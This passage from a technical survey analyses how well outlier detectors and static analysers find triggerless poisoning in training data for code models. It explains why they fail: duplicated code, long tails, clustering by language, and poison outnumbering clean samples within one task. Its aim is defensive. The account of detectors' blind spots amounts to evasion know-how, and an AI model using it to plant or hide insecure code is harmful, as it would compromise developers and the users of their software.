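This limit holds for any fixed representation, whichever network or layer it comes from, because passing two distributions through the same map can't increase the chi-squared divergence between them (*On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, 2020). Training on the poisoned data also doesn't help a network separate exact copies from natural insecure samples, since nothing in the data marks which samples are the copies.

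The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a detector might still succeed when p is above this limit. But spectral separability also puts an upper limit on p. A cut-off that catches more than 1 − ε of the planted samples must also catch more than 1 − ε of the natural samples with the same pattern, and so more than p(1 − ε) of the clean data. The definition requires it to catch less than ε of the clean data, so, apart from ties at the cut-off, separability requires p < ε/(1 − ε).

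| Contamination rate ε | The lemma can apply only if p is at most | Separability is possible only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 25% |

The lemma applies only if planted samples outnumber accidental ones with the same pattern by more than six to one. The distributions are separable only if planted samples outnumber accidental ones, which is also the requirement for a defender who knows both distributions to achieve a precision above one half.

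The lemma covers only contamination rates below 50%, so it can never apply to a pattern with a natural rate above 7.7%. The missing certificate check has a rate of about 11% among files that fetch web pages, so the lemma does not apply to it there. If the defender examines a whole dataset instead of one task, the natural rate is much lower, but so is the contamination rate. The finite-sample version of the lemma is stricter, requiring a natural rate of at most 0.5% at ε = 5%.

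A detector can fail even when the limit is satisfied, because the representation must also capture the pattern. The ideal representation for a missing certificate check would be a single number, 1 if the check is missing and 0 otherwise, which reaches the upper bound exactly. A general-purpose network also represents features such as the task, the length of the code and the libraries it uses, which can vary far more than the security of one call.

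The lemma can apply in more cases when the poison differs from natural insecure code in other ways. In the earlier example, where an attacker has an AI model write the insecure samples, the combination of pattern and style occurs naturally at a rate of 0.5%, so the lemma could apply at ε = 5%. If clean data never contain the pattern, as appears to be the case in the datasets of Cotroneo and colleagues and of Improta, χ² is infinite and imposes no limit.

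### Does training amplify poison without a trigger?

Spectral signatures rely on the network turning a small difference in the input into a large one in the representation. Tran and colleagues argue that it will, because a classifier strengthens the signals that help it predict the label. If someone marks a picture of a plane and labels it "bird", the mark is the only good evidence for that label. They base the argument on the fact that the backdoor changes the label.

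Detection may not require a changed label. Hayase and colleagues also tested attacks in which every planted image keeps its correct label but carries a visible mark. The attacker distorts these images until they are hard to recognise, which makes the network more likely to rely on the mark. SPECTRE found all the planted images in each of nine experiments. Spectral signatures found all of them in two of the experiments with 250 planted images, but only 47 in the third. With 125 or fewer planted images, they found between 0 and 28. Detection seems to depend mainly on the planted feature helping the network predict its target.

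Triggerless poison in code usually fails this condition because the task description does not indicate whether secure or insecure code will follow. If 20% of the samples for a task skip the certificate check, the best prediction just before the relevant call is a 20% chance of skipping it, whether the sample is planted or secure. Once the model has processed the call, its representations of the two versions differ. But training strengthens that difference only if it helps predict the rest of the code, which is identical when the versions differ by only two tokens.

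The argument is weaker if the planted samples share a distinctive style. An unusual comment or variable name early in the code would then act as an accidental trigger, because it would help the model predict the insecure call, and training might strengthen its signal much as it strengthens a deliberate trigger's.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of their own results supports the same conclusion. They suggest that planted samples stand out because a network must learn to distinguish their original class from their new one, but doesn't need to learn differences within a class. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the network separated these digits from one another much less clearly than it separated them from the poison. Secure and insecure code for the same request are closer to variation within a class, although a code generator does have to learn how often each version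 occurs.

Even when poisoned examples contain a trigger, their representations may not separate from clean ones at a given layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted representations of 2,000 images, 10% of them poisoned, at several depths of a network. For one attack, the poisoned images were separate in the shallow and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. For another, which subtly warps the image, they were not clearly separate at most layers. Two-dimensional plots like these can hide differences in the full representation, but they give a defender little reason to trust any single layer.

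The clearest example of spectral signatures failing without a visible trigger comes from images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) studied planted images that look normal, have correct labels and do not show the trigger, which appears only when someone uses the finished model. In the main experiment, the attack reduced accuracy on images with the trigger from 99% to 44%. The paper also tested spectral signatures on ten pairs of image classes. Each target class contained 800 clean and 100 planted images, of which the detector flagged 135.

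| Pairs of classes | Planted images found, out of 100 | Expected from flagging at random |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs | 0 in each | 15 |
| One pair | 8 | 15 |
| One pair | 55 | 15 |

Over all ten pairs, the detector found 63 of 1,000 planted images. Random flagging would have found about 150, so the detector's lift was about 0.4. It found none in eight of the pairs, which is far too unlikely to be chance, so the planted images must have been closer to the centre than most clean ones along the direction the detector chose. A detector that ranks samples by how extreme they are can do worse than chance when the poisoned samples are less extreme than most clean ones.

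This result is weaker evidence about amplification than it appears. In the main set-up, Saha and colleagues trained only the last layer of the network, so training could not have changed the representations. The experiment shows what can happen when nothing amplifies the poison, but not whether full training would have amplified it. When they trained three layers, using a variant of the attack, accuracy on images with the trigger was 65%, compared with 50% for one layer. They did not report how well spectral signatures worked in that case.

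The attack also differs from triggerless poisoning of code because it still prepares the model to respond to a trigger. Its attacker also designs the images using knowledge of the network's representations, whereas the attacker in Cotroneo and colleagues' threat model knows nothing about the network. Hayase and colleagues left open how well defences such as SPECTRE work against hidden triggers. Whitening might reveal poison that spectral signatures miss because they score examples along a direction that doesn't separate poisoned from clean data.

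## Assumptions that fail for code corpora

The guarantees for outlier detection depend on assumptions about the clean data. Labelled collections of small images meet these assumptions fairly well because the images are mostly distinct and each class is fairly uniform. Public code differs in ways that can make a detector flag clean samples, miss planted ones, or both.

### Independent draws

Huber's model treats every sample as an independent draw from the mixture F. But developers copy files between projects, and a fork on GitHub starts as a complete copy of another repository. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (2020) describes other ways whole projects get duplicated, such as abandoned attempts to develop a copy further. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, cites an earlier finding that 70% of the files on GitHub were clones. In the code collected for *The BigScience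 ROOTS Corpus* (2023), almost 32% of the data were near-duplicates.

Some newer training sets also include old versions of each file, which adds far more repetition. Chopra measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and 25 mature ones. The full history of a typical repository held 19 times as much text as its current code, and the full history of a mature one held 89 times as much. Published training sets use only parts of these histories, but in the mature repositories, changes that each touched only one file still held 17.5 times as much text as the current code.

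Copies make counts less reliable. In the earlier example of 100,000 samples with a natural rate p of 5%, a clean dataset contained about 5,000 samples with the insecure pattern, with a standard deviation of 69. If the clean data are instead 5,000 distinct files in 20 copies each, the expected count is the same, but its standard deviation rises by a factor of √20, to 308. The alarm threshold of 5,240 was wrong less than one time in a thousand when samples were independent. With the copies, it would raise a false alarm for about 22% of clean datasets and miss the poison in about 22% of poisoned ones.

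Copied files can cause both false alarms and missed poison. Hundreds of near-identical copies of a harmless file form a small, tight cluster, which activation clustering may flag as poison. If many people have forked a repository that contains a planted file, that file has close neighbours, so a detector that flags isolated samples may miss it.

*The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) examined ten public datasets and notes that exact matching misses many files that differ only in details such as whitespace or comments. Exact matching removed almost nothing from Chopra's histories, because every version of a file differs from the others. The usual remedy is a program that groups files sharing most of their five-token sequences and keeps one file from each group. With a threshold of 70% overlap, one widely used script run across all versions left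 about twice as much text as the current code contains. With a threshold of 90%, it left four to six times as much.

Deduplication can also change the quantities a defender wants to measure, so a natural rate measured beforehand may be wrong afterwards. Suppose a planted 45-token snippet differs from a public original in two adjacent tokens. The two versions share 35 of their 47 distinct five-token sequences, or 74%, so the script would probably group them and delete one. It keeps whichever came first in its input, whether or not that version is secure. For the same reason, it kept the current version of only 52% of files in typical repositories, and an older version may predate a security fix.

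### Light tails

A filter removes samples that lie too far from the centre, so it works well only if few clean samples lie that far out. In the earlier Gaussian example, about a third of the samples removed at a cut-off of 3 standard deviations were clean. If the defender can assume only that the variance is finite, up to one in nine clean samples could lie beyond that cut-off, and in the worst case the filter would remove about 22 clean samples for every outlier.

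Code has long tails in several respects, including the length of functions and the size of changes. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions that includes versions from before and after security fixes. The shortest fifth of its functions have fewer than 80 tokens and the longest fifth more than 660, with some above 4,000. In the typical repository that Chopra measured, a tenth of the changes contributed 78% of the new text. The largest changes were often harmless, such as copying in another project's library.

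Token frequencies are skewed as well. The 960 secure snippets in Improta's dataset contain about 42,000 tokens, of which 4,008 are distinct. Word frequencies often follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word appears 1/n times as often as the most common one. If these tokens did too, half of the distinct ones would appear only once or twice.

Rare features can look extreme even when they are harmless. If a yes-or-no feature occurs in a share q of samples, the samples that have it lie √((1−q)/q) standard deviations from the mean. In the earlier example, the 0.1% of clean files that fetch web pages in an unusual but harmless way lie 32 standard deviations out, while the 11% that skip the certificate check lie only 2.8 out. If a detector rescales all features to the same variance and removes a fixed number of samples, these false alarms also cause misses, because harmless samples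 are removed in place of poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduces the number of dimensions before rescaling, which limits the problem but may discard the feature that identifies the poison.

Some methods need the poison itself to lie in the tails. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, estimate the contamination rate ε without any model of the outliers. In one version of their method, if the fitted model of the clean data is correct, a large dataset gives the estimate

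ε × (1 − ρ/C)

Here C is the clean density, raised to a power the user chooses, averaged over clean samples, and ρ is the same quantity averaged over planted samples. If planted samples lie where clean ones almost never occur, ρ is close to zero and the estimate is accurate. If planted samples are as typical as clean ones, ρ equals C and the estimate is zero. For a defender who records only whether each file skips the check and uses a power of 1, the estimate is about 86% of the true rate when p is 11% and zero when p is 50%.

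### One clean population

Spectral methods work best when clean samples form a single group, so that the poison is the main source of extra variance. A code corpus contains many groups. *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (2023) plotted CodeT5+ representations of Go, Python and C# code along their leading directions of variance, and the samples clustered by programming language. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) used representations from three other models to sort programming languages into six families, including one with C, C++, Java and Swift.

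Differences between programming languages can easily add more variance to a dataset than the poison does. Suppose half of a dataset is Python and half is C, and their average representations are a distance Δ apart. This adds Δ²/4 to the variance along the line between them. If 1% of the data is poison at a distance δ from the clean average, it adds only about δ²/100 in its own direction. To add more variance than the language difference, the poison would have to be more than about five times as far from the clean average as the two languages are from each other.

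If the difference between languages determines the leading direction, a detector may flag the less common language. With 90% Python and 10% C, the C samples lie nine times as far from the overall average as the Python samples, so their squared scores are about 81 times as high. The detector would mostly flag harmless C code and miss most of the poison in Python.

Analysing each language separately would avoid this problem, but different tasks within a language also separate. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on eight code models' representations of C functions. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random sample of one kind scores higher than a random sample of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUROC was 0.877 for distinguishing two types of weakness, such as buffer overflows and command injection,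 while the best AUROC for distinguishing vulnerable functions from secure ones was 0.648. In these models, the kind of code affects the representation much more clearly than its security does.

In Improta's results on unpoisoned Python data, activation clustering wrongly labelled 61% of the samples as poisoned in one configuration and only 1% in another. The dataset contains only Python, so differences between languages can't explain these results.

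### Labels to sort by

Image detectors reduce this variation by examining one class at a time, which also makes the poison a larger share of the data examined. When Tran and colleagues planted 250 pictures in a class of 5,000, the pictures made up 4.8% of that class but only 0.5% of the whole dataset. The condition for spectral separability requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations between clean and planted samples at 4.8%, and about 35 at 0.5%.

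Training samples for a code generator can't be sorted by class, because each output is a sequence of tokens and almost every one is unique. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, had the same problem with models that predict a piece of code's name. They point out that earlier tests of spectral signatures assumed that the defender knew the attacker's target, which is unrealistic when outputs are sequences. They therefore ranked all samples together. The single direction of greatest variance did not work well enough for code, so they used several leading directions and found almost all of the poisoned samples.

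Those samples all had triggers made of added code that never runs. Detection also depended on the representation. Token counts did not separate the poison. The encoder's output separated it well in a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, but not in one that reads its syntax tree. Using more directions gives more chances to detect poison, but it also picks up more legitimate differences between tasks, so it may not help when there is no trigger.

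A defender could instead use the samples' descriptions to group them by task, but each group may be too small. With CodeBERT's 768-dimensional representations and a local contamination rate of 5%, the finite-sample guarantee for spectral signatures would need about 15,000 samples per task, before any constant factor, while Improta's whole training set had 1,200.

### Contamination of whole samples

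In Huber's model, each sample comes entirely from D or entirely from W. Statisticians call this casewise contamination, because each case, or row, of a data table is either clean or an outlier. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews methods for data in which individual cells are wrong but the rest of the row is sound.

Even a few bad cells can affect most rows. If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell is

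1 − (1−ε)^d

If 5% of cells are bad, independently of one another, 51% of rows contain at least one bad cell when there are 14 columns, and 97% do when there are 70. Casewise methods then fail because they need more than half of the rows to be entirely clean. Many of them also treat all rotations of the data alike, and a rotation mixes every cell in a row with the others. Hubert and colleagues show that, for data with d columns, any estimate of the centre with this property can break down once about 1/d of the cells in each column are bad, because that is enough to put one bad cell in every row.

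Triggerless poison fits neither model exactly. In Cotroneo and colleagues' example, the attacker changes two tokens, and an insecure snippet in their data has about 45, so nearly all of the snippet matches the secure version. Unlike cellwise errors, however, the changes are not scattered independently. If 5% of snippets are poisoned this way, only about 0.2% of all tokens change, and 95% of snippets are untouched. The main problem is therefore detection rather than breakdown, because a casewise detector assesses each snippet as a whole and nearly all of a poisoned snippet is ordinary.

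Looking for odd tokens instead can cause many false alarms. If 1% of the tokens in clean code are unusual, about 36% of clean 45-token snippets contain at least one. The best cellwise methods compare each cell with the rest of its row. In a dataset of cars that Hubert and colleagues discuss, the width given for one Fiat is normal for cars in general but too small for a car with its speed and acceleration. A skipped certificate check is odd in the same way when the description specifies a secure connection. Cellwise methods can't be applied directly to code, because the tenth token of one program has no particular relation to the tenth token of another.

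### How averaging hides a small change

Many studies represent a snippet by the average of its tokens' representations. Suppose token representations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and an attacker shifts two of 45 tokens by 5. The snippet's average moves by 10/45, or 0.22. The averages of clean snippets have a standard deviation of 1/√45, or 0.15, so the planted snippet is only about 1.5 standard deviations from its secure version. In a function of 500 tokens, the same two-token change moves the average by 0.45 standard deviations.

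Taking the largest value instead of the average preserves more of the change. The largest of 45 ordinary values is typically about 2.2, and the largest of 500 about 3, so a shift of 5 would usually stand out. But one unusual harmless token would stand out just as much. In real models, each token's representation also depends on its neighbours, so a change may spread to other tokens, and averaging may dilute it less than in this example.

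Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared 3,789 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul with their patched versions, using token-averaged representations from five code models. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, was between 0.977 and 0.999 for each model. These values show that the difference between the two versions is a small part of the representation. They don't prove that the difference is lost, since unrelated functions can also have similar averages.

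Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested four ways of combining token representations in five models. For each model, the method that worked best on the training data took a maximum over single tokens or short windows, not the plain average. An example in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that security is easier to see token by token. The researchers found a direction associated with secure code and scored the tokens of two Python functions along it. The highest scores were in the secure function, and tokens in the insecure one had strongly negative scores.

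Many older models read only about the first 512 tokens, so a change later in the code never reaches the representation. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than that. Bian and colleagues found that among vulnerable functions in PrimeVul with more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lay entirely beyond the first 510. In those cases, a detector that reads only the beginning receives identical input for the vulnerable and fixed versions. This problem affects whole functions and files more than short snippets like Improta's.

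### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Pairs of functions from before and after a security fix can be used to test whether a representation captures security. They resemble the pairs in triggerless poisoning, except that the attacker turns secure code into insecure code. *PatchCon* (2026), a method for training vulnerability detectors, gives security-fix pairs extra weight because the two functions in each pair are harder to tell apart than a random vulnerable function and a random safe one.

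Three studies each tested whether a detector scores the vulnerable version of a function above the fixed version, which guessing would get right half the time, and how well it separates individual vulnerable functions from non-vulnerable ones.

| Study | Code and models | Vulnerable version scores higher | AUROC for single functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | C and C++, four fine-tuned detectors | 42–46% of pairs | 0.67–0.71 at similar lengths |
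| Melo and colleagues | C, eight models | 83–88% at most layers | About 0.65 at best |
| Wiryadi | Python, five models | 61–67%, for new types of weakness | 0.77–0.85, for familiar types |

The detectors that Bian and colleagues tested did worse than guessing on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions because they relied on length. In PrimeVul, 0.27% of the shortest functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest, so a detector can do well overall by flagging long functions. But 81% of fixes make a function longer, for example by adding a check, so the detector rates the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable. For fixes that lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in only 26% of pairs.

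To check this explanation, the researchers took 133 pairs in which the fix had added code, and padded the vulnerable versions to the length of the fixed ones. Before padding, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in 12% of these pairs. Padding with unrelated comments from other code raised this to 83%, though other kinds of padding gave figures as low as 28%. Relying on length causes false alarms on long safe functions and misses on short vulnerable ones. It may also fail to carry over between datasets, since the insecure snippets in Improta's data are longer on average than the secure ones.

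Melo and colleagues found a single direction along which the vulnerable version of a function usually lies further than its fix. Their results for single functions are much weaker because functions differ in many ways unrelated to security, and these differences cancel out only when a function is compared with its own fix. Removing the effect of length made almost no difference. However, the direction may partly reflect how edited code differs from the original, not security alone.

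A defender usually sees only one version of each sample, so the results for single functions matter more. If scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.648 would mean that the average scores of vulnerable and secure functions were only 0.54 standard deviations apart, far less than the condition for spectral separability requires. At a contamination rate of 5%, a detector with this AUROC and a false-positive rate of 5% would find about 13% of the poisoned samples, with a precision of 12%.

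*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a model's internal representations judged 66% to 82% of samples correctly, so the representations contain some information about security. But these classifiers learned from labelled examples of vulnerable and secure code. An outlier detector has no labels, and finds this information only if security is among the largest sources of variation. Otherwise, it misses the poison and flags samples that are extreme for some other reason.

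### Poison as a small minority

Robust methods assume that most of the data are clean. This is usually true of a whole training set, but an attack on one task can add enough poison to outnumber the clean samples for that task. Suppose a dataset of a million samples contains 200 secure ones for some task, and an attacker adds 300 insecure ones. The contamination rate ε of the whole dataset is 0.03%, but 300 of the 500 samples for that task are poisoned, a local contamination rate of 60%.

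No method that assumes the majority is clean can work on those 500 samples. The breakdown value of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far from its original value. Hubert and colleagues explain that for any estimate of the centre that shifts along with the data, this value is at most about one half, or about 250 of the 500 samples. The limit follows from symmetry, because if bad samples can make up half of the data, the method cannot determine which half is clean. A detector that flagged the less common version would flag all 200 secure samples and miss all 300 planted ones.

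Copies can contribute to such a majority. Chopra found that after a developer fixes a bug, the fixed lines typically survive in 18 later versions of the affected files. Planted lines that nobody notices could persist the same way, so 300 poisoned samples in a training set built from file histories may come from far fewer separate edits.

Below a local rate of one half, a defender can still learn something about the clean code. Let f be the observed share of insecure samples for the task, and let ε now stand for the local rate. If a share w of the planted samples count as insecure, then

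f = εw + (1−ε)p

where p is the insecure share of the clean samples. The defender may not know w, because an attacker might also plant harmless samples, or an analyser might miss some of the flaws. But w must lie between 0 and 1, so p must lie between

(f−ε)/(1−ε) and f/(1−ε)

with any value below 0% or above 100% cut off at that limit. If 12% of the samples for a task are insecure and the local rate is 10%, the insecure share of the clean samples is between 2.2% and 13.3%. The same range applies if the defender knows only that the local rate is at most 10%.

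| Local contamination rate | Range for p if f = 12% | Range for p if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4% to 12.6% | 47.4% to 52.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% to 13.3% | 44.4% to 55.6% |
| 25% | 0% to 16% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| 40% | 0% to 20% | 16.7% to 83.3% |
| 50% | 0% to 24% | 0% to 100% |

More data would not narrow these ranges, because they exist only because the defender doesn't know which samples are planted. If the defender is sure that every planted sample is insecure, p is at the lower end of its range. In the example with 300 planted samples, f and ε are both 60%, and the range runs from 0% to 100%.

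How the defender groups samples therefore involves a trade-off. In the whole dataset, the 300 planted samples are a tiny minority, and differences between languages and tasks can easily hide them. Examining each task separately removes most of those differences, but the planted samples may then outnumber the clean ones. A defender who knew from another source how common the insecure pattern is in clean code would avoid this breakdown, because they would no longer have to assume that the majority is clean.

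## What detection experiments on code have found

The most direct test of outlier detectors on triggerless poison is a 2025 study by Improta. She applied spectral signatures, activation clustering and the static analyser Semgrep to the same poisoned training data and found none of them reliable. Calculations from her published figures also suggest that the detectors may have responded to a sample's task type as much as to the poison.

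### The data and the models

Improta extended Cotroneo and colleagues' dataset with Python code and descriptions from public sources. She inspected the new samples by hand, classified their flaws by weakness type, and wrote a secure counterpart for every insecure snippet. Judging by the totals, 960 descriptions have only secure code and 375 have both a secure and an insecure version. She set aside 100 of the insecure samples for testing.

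She then fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, a relative of CodeT5+ that also uses the syntactic structure of code. The contamination rate ε ranged from 0% to 20% in steps of five percentage points, each step adding 60 poisoned samples. CodeBERT wrote poor code at every rate, scoring about 10 out of 100 for similarity to the reference solutions, compared with 48 for CodeT5+ and 46 for AST-T5.

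The study does not report how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code. The evidence that such poison works comes from the 2024 attack study, which covered CodeBERT and CodeT5+ but not AST-T5.

### Spectral signatures

The best result for spectral signatures was an F1-score of 0.34, with 50% precision and 25% recall, for CodeT5+ at a contamination rate of 20%. An F1-score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because it tends to rise with the contamination rate even if the detector gets no better.

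In almost every setting, the detector flagged about 10% of the samples, whatever the contamination rate ε. Flagging 10% of the samples at random would give a recall of 10% and a precision equal to ε. The table compares the detector with this baseline. The paper does not report the baseline or the lifts, but they follow from its precision and recall figures.

| Contamination rate | F1, random flagging | CodeT5+: F1 (lift) | AST-T5: F1 (lift) | CodeBERT: F1 (lift) |
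|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 (2.8) | 0.07 (1.4) | 0.07 (1.0) |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 (2.1) | 0.08 (0.8) | 0.05 (0.5) |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.31 (2.8) | 0.07 (0.6) | 0.06 (0.5) |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.34 (2.5) | 0.17 (1.3) | 0.02 (0.2) |

For CodeT5+, F1 nearly doubled as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 20%. Improta suggests that more poisoned samples helped the detector to separate them, but its lift over random flagging stayed between 2.1 and 2.8, so the higher F1 mostly reflects the larger share of poison. At 5%, the detector found about 17 of the 60 poisoned samples, while random flagging would have found 6. The fixed quota also limited F1. At 20%, even a perfect ranking would have found only 120 of the 240 poisoned samples, for an F1 of 0.67.

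For AST-T5, detection was not clearly better than chance at any of the rates tested. Its best result was at 20%, where it found about 29 poisoned samples. Random flagging would have found 23 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.

With CodeBERT at 20%, the detector found about 4 of the 240 poisoned samples, far fewer than the 24 that random flagging would have found. Improta attributes CodeBERT's results to its weak representations, but representations with no information about the poison would give a lift near 1, not 0.2. The poisoned samples must have been less extreme than most clean ones along the directions the detector used, as in the experiment with hidden triggers in images.

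### A response to the task or to the poison?

Improta took the representations from each model's encoder, the part that reads the input, which here is the description. The attack leaves the descriptions unchanged, and the paper does not mention passing the code through the encoder as well. If the study encoded only the descriptions, a poisoned sample and its secure counterpart would have identical representations, and the detector could separate poisoned from clean samples only if the targeted descriptions were unusual as a group.

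The results for CodeT5+ fit this explanation. The training set had 1,200 samples, which matches the 960 descriptions with only secure code plus 240 of those with both versions. All the poisoned samples were among those 240. Suppose the detector always flagged a quarter of the 240, secure or not, along with 60 of the other samples. Its recall would be 25% at every contamination rate, and its precision would be 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50% as the rate rose. The actual recall was between 21% and 28%, and the precision was 14%, 21%, 42% and 50%.

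A detector that recognised a quarter of the poison and ignored its secure counterparts would produce similar figures. Distinguishing the two cases requires the number of the 240 that the detector flagged before any poisoning, which the study does not report. If that number was about 60, the detector was finding security-related tasks rather than poison.

### Activation clustering

Improta tested four versions of activation clustering, combining two dimensionality reduction methods with two clustering methods. Activation clustering uses the model's last hidden layer, which presumably belongs to the decoder and so can depend on the code as well as the description. The best F1-scores were 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, both at 20% contamination. CodeBERT's scores were often near zero.

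When 20% of samples are poisoned, flagging every sample gives an F1 of 0.33, because precision is 20% and recall is 100%. The best result for CodeT5+ is therefore hardly better than discarding all the data. An F1 of 0.40 is a real but small improvement. It could mean 30% precision with 60% recall, or 50% precision with 33% recall, so the lift over the 20% base rate was probably between 1.5 and 2.5.

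These are also the best of many results, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which version to choose. One combination of methods did better for AST-T5 at high poisoning rates, and another sometimes did better for CodeT5+. The false-positive rates of 1% and 61% on unpoisoned data both came from CodeT5+, and one version flagged 55% of the clean samples for AST-T5. A defender who saw that many samples flagged could not tell whether the dataset was heavily poisoned or entirely clean.

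### Semgrep

Semgrep checks code against rules for known insecure patterns, so it uses information about the poison that the outlier detectors lack. It doesn't depend on a trained model, so it has one result for each contamination rate. The counts at 15% in the table below are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| Contamination rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Secure samples flagged | Precision | F1 | Lift |
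|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none present | 91 of 1,200 | – | – | – |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 30% | 0.40 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 54% | 0.57 | 5.4 |
| 15% | 110 of 180 | 52 of 1,020 | 68% | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 80% | 0.70 | 4.0 |

Semgrep did better than the outlier detectors. At 10%, it flagged 135 samples, of which 73 were poisoned. Spectral signatures on CodeT5+ flagged about 120, of which about 25 were poisoned.

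The rise in F1 is again weak evidence that the tool got better, since its recall barely changed. With a recall of 60% and the original false-positive rate of 7.6%, raising the contamination rate from 5% to 20% would by itself raise F1 from 0.39 to 0.63. Most of the remaining gain has to do with how Improta built the datasets.

The even steps in the contamination rate imply that poisoned samples replaced secure ones rather than being added to them, and Semgrep's accuracies support this. At 20% contamination, Semgrep made 129 errors. With a total of 1,200 samples, that gives the published accuracy of 89%. If 240 poisoned samples had been added instead, the total would have been 1,440 and the accuracy 91%. The accuracies at 5%, 10% and 15% also fit a constant total of 1,200, but not one that grows by 60 at each step.

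Because the insecure versions replaced their secure counterparts, the false alarms on those counterparts disappeared too. The number of secure samples flagged fell from 91 to 38 as 240 of them left the dataset, so Semgrep must have flagged 53 of those 240. This gives three alarm rates, none of which the paper reports separately:

| Kind of sample | Share that Semgrep flagged |
|---|---|
| Insecure versions | 62% |
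| Their secure counterparts | 22% |
| Secure code for other descriptions | 4% |

Semgrep's alarms therefore depend partly on the kind of task. The tool flags secure code for the targeted tasks over five times as often as other secure code. If the poisoned samples had been added to the dataset, as in Huber's model, all 91 false alarms would have remained, and precision with 240 poisoned samples would have been 62% instead of 80%.

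The gap between 62% and 22% matters most to a defender who examines one task at a time. If 10% of the samples for a targeted task were poisoned and the rest were secure, only about 24% of Semgrep's alarms would be correct. Using the overall false-positive rate of 7.6% would give an estimate of 48%.

Precision falls quickly at lower contamination rates. With Semgrep's recall of 60% and false-positive rate of 7.6%, precision at a contamination rate of 1% would be about 7%. In a dataset of 10,000 samples, Semgrep would find 60 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag about 750 clean ones.

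That false-positive rate comes from a collection of security-related code, and ordinary code may trigger far fewer alarms. Semgrep flagged security issues in only about 1% of functions in The Stack. At that rate, precision would be about 38%. Most of the other alarms would point to real flaws that programmers introduced by accident, so removing the flagged code would still make the training data safer.

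Attackers can also disguise insecure code so that analysers miss it, which would lower recall. Newer language models may detect disguised code more reliably. Yan and colleagues tested several models on 300 samples of disguised vulnerable code, using prompts that didn't name the flaw. GPT-4 identified the flaw in 36% of the samples disguised to evade static analysers and 12% of those disguised to evade GPT-4 itself, while GPT-5 mini identified about 95% of both. The test contained no secure code, so it didn't measure whether these models would also flag secure versions of the same code.

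### Small models, small datasets and high rates

Improta's models have about 220 million parameters, and her training set has 1,200 samples. Larger models may represent security more clearly, which would help a detector that uses the right feature. They also represent many other features, and a larger corpus contains more varied clean code, so it is hard to predict whether outlier detection would get better or worse.

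The contamination rates were high enough to favour the detectors. The lowest was 5%, while Cotroneo and colleagues had already carried out successful attacks at 2.9%. The clean data were also entirely secure, so the detectors could not mistake accidental flaws for poison. The study reports only one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if the same model were retrained.

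No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with larger models. The closest result from 2026 concerns a different kind of poison, intended to deter developers from training on code without permission. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added fragments of working but useless code to Java functions. This left the functions' behaviour unchanged but made models trained on them worse at programming. Like triggerless poison, the altered functions still work correctly, but they contain no deliberate vulnerabilities.

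The dataset contained 100,000 functions and was over 80 times the size of Improta's. The table shows the share of poisoned and clean functions that each detector flagged.

| Contamination rate | Spectral signatures: poisoned / clean | Activation clustering: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% / 7% | 13% / 14% |
| 10% | 17% / 6% | 72% / 42% |
| 50% | 9% / 6% | 15% / 65% |

At 1% poison, both detectors were no better than chance. At 10%, their lifts were about 2.4 and 1.6, similar to the better results in Improta's study. At 50%, activation clustering mostly flagged clean functions, and removing everything it flagged would have raised the share of poison from 50% to 71%. This kind of failure is expected when poison is no longer a minority.

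Xiao and colleagues also tried two detectors designed for code. With 10% of the functions poisoned, the first detector found 41% of the poisoned functions but also flagged 24% of the clean ones, and the second found 54% but flagged 43%. A function flagged by the first was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, and a function flagged by the second only about 1.2 times as likely.

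Deciding whether a model is poisoned has proved easier than finding the poisoned samples. Yan and colleagues' scanner had an average F1 of about 0.98 on models attacked with and without triggers, and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. However, the researchers specified which type of vulnerability the scanner should look for and supplied suitable prompts.

### Earlier tests on code completion

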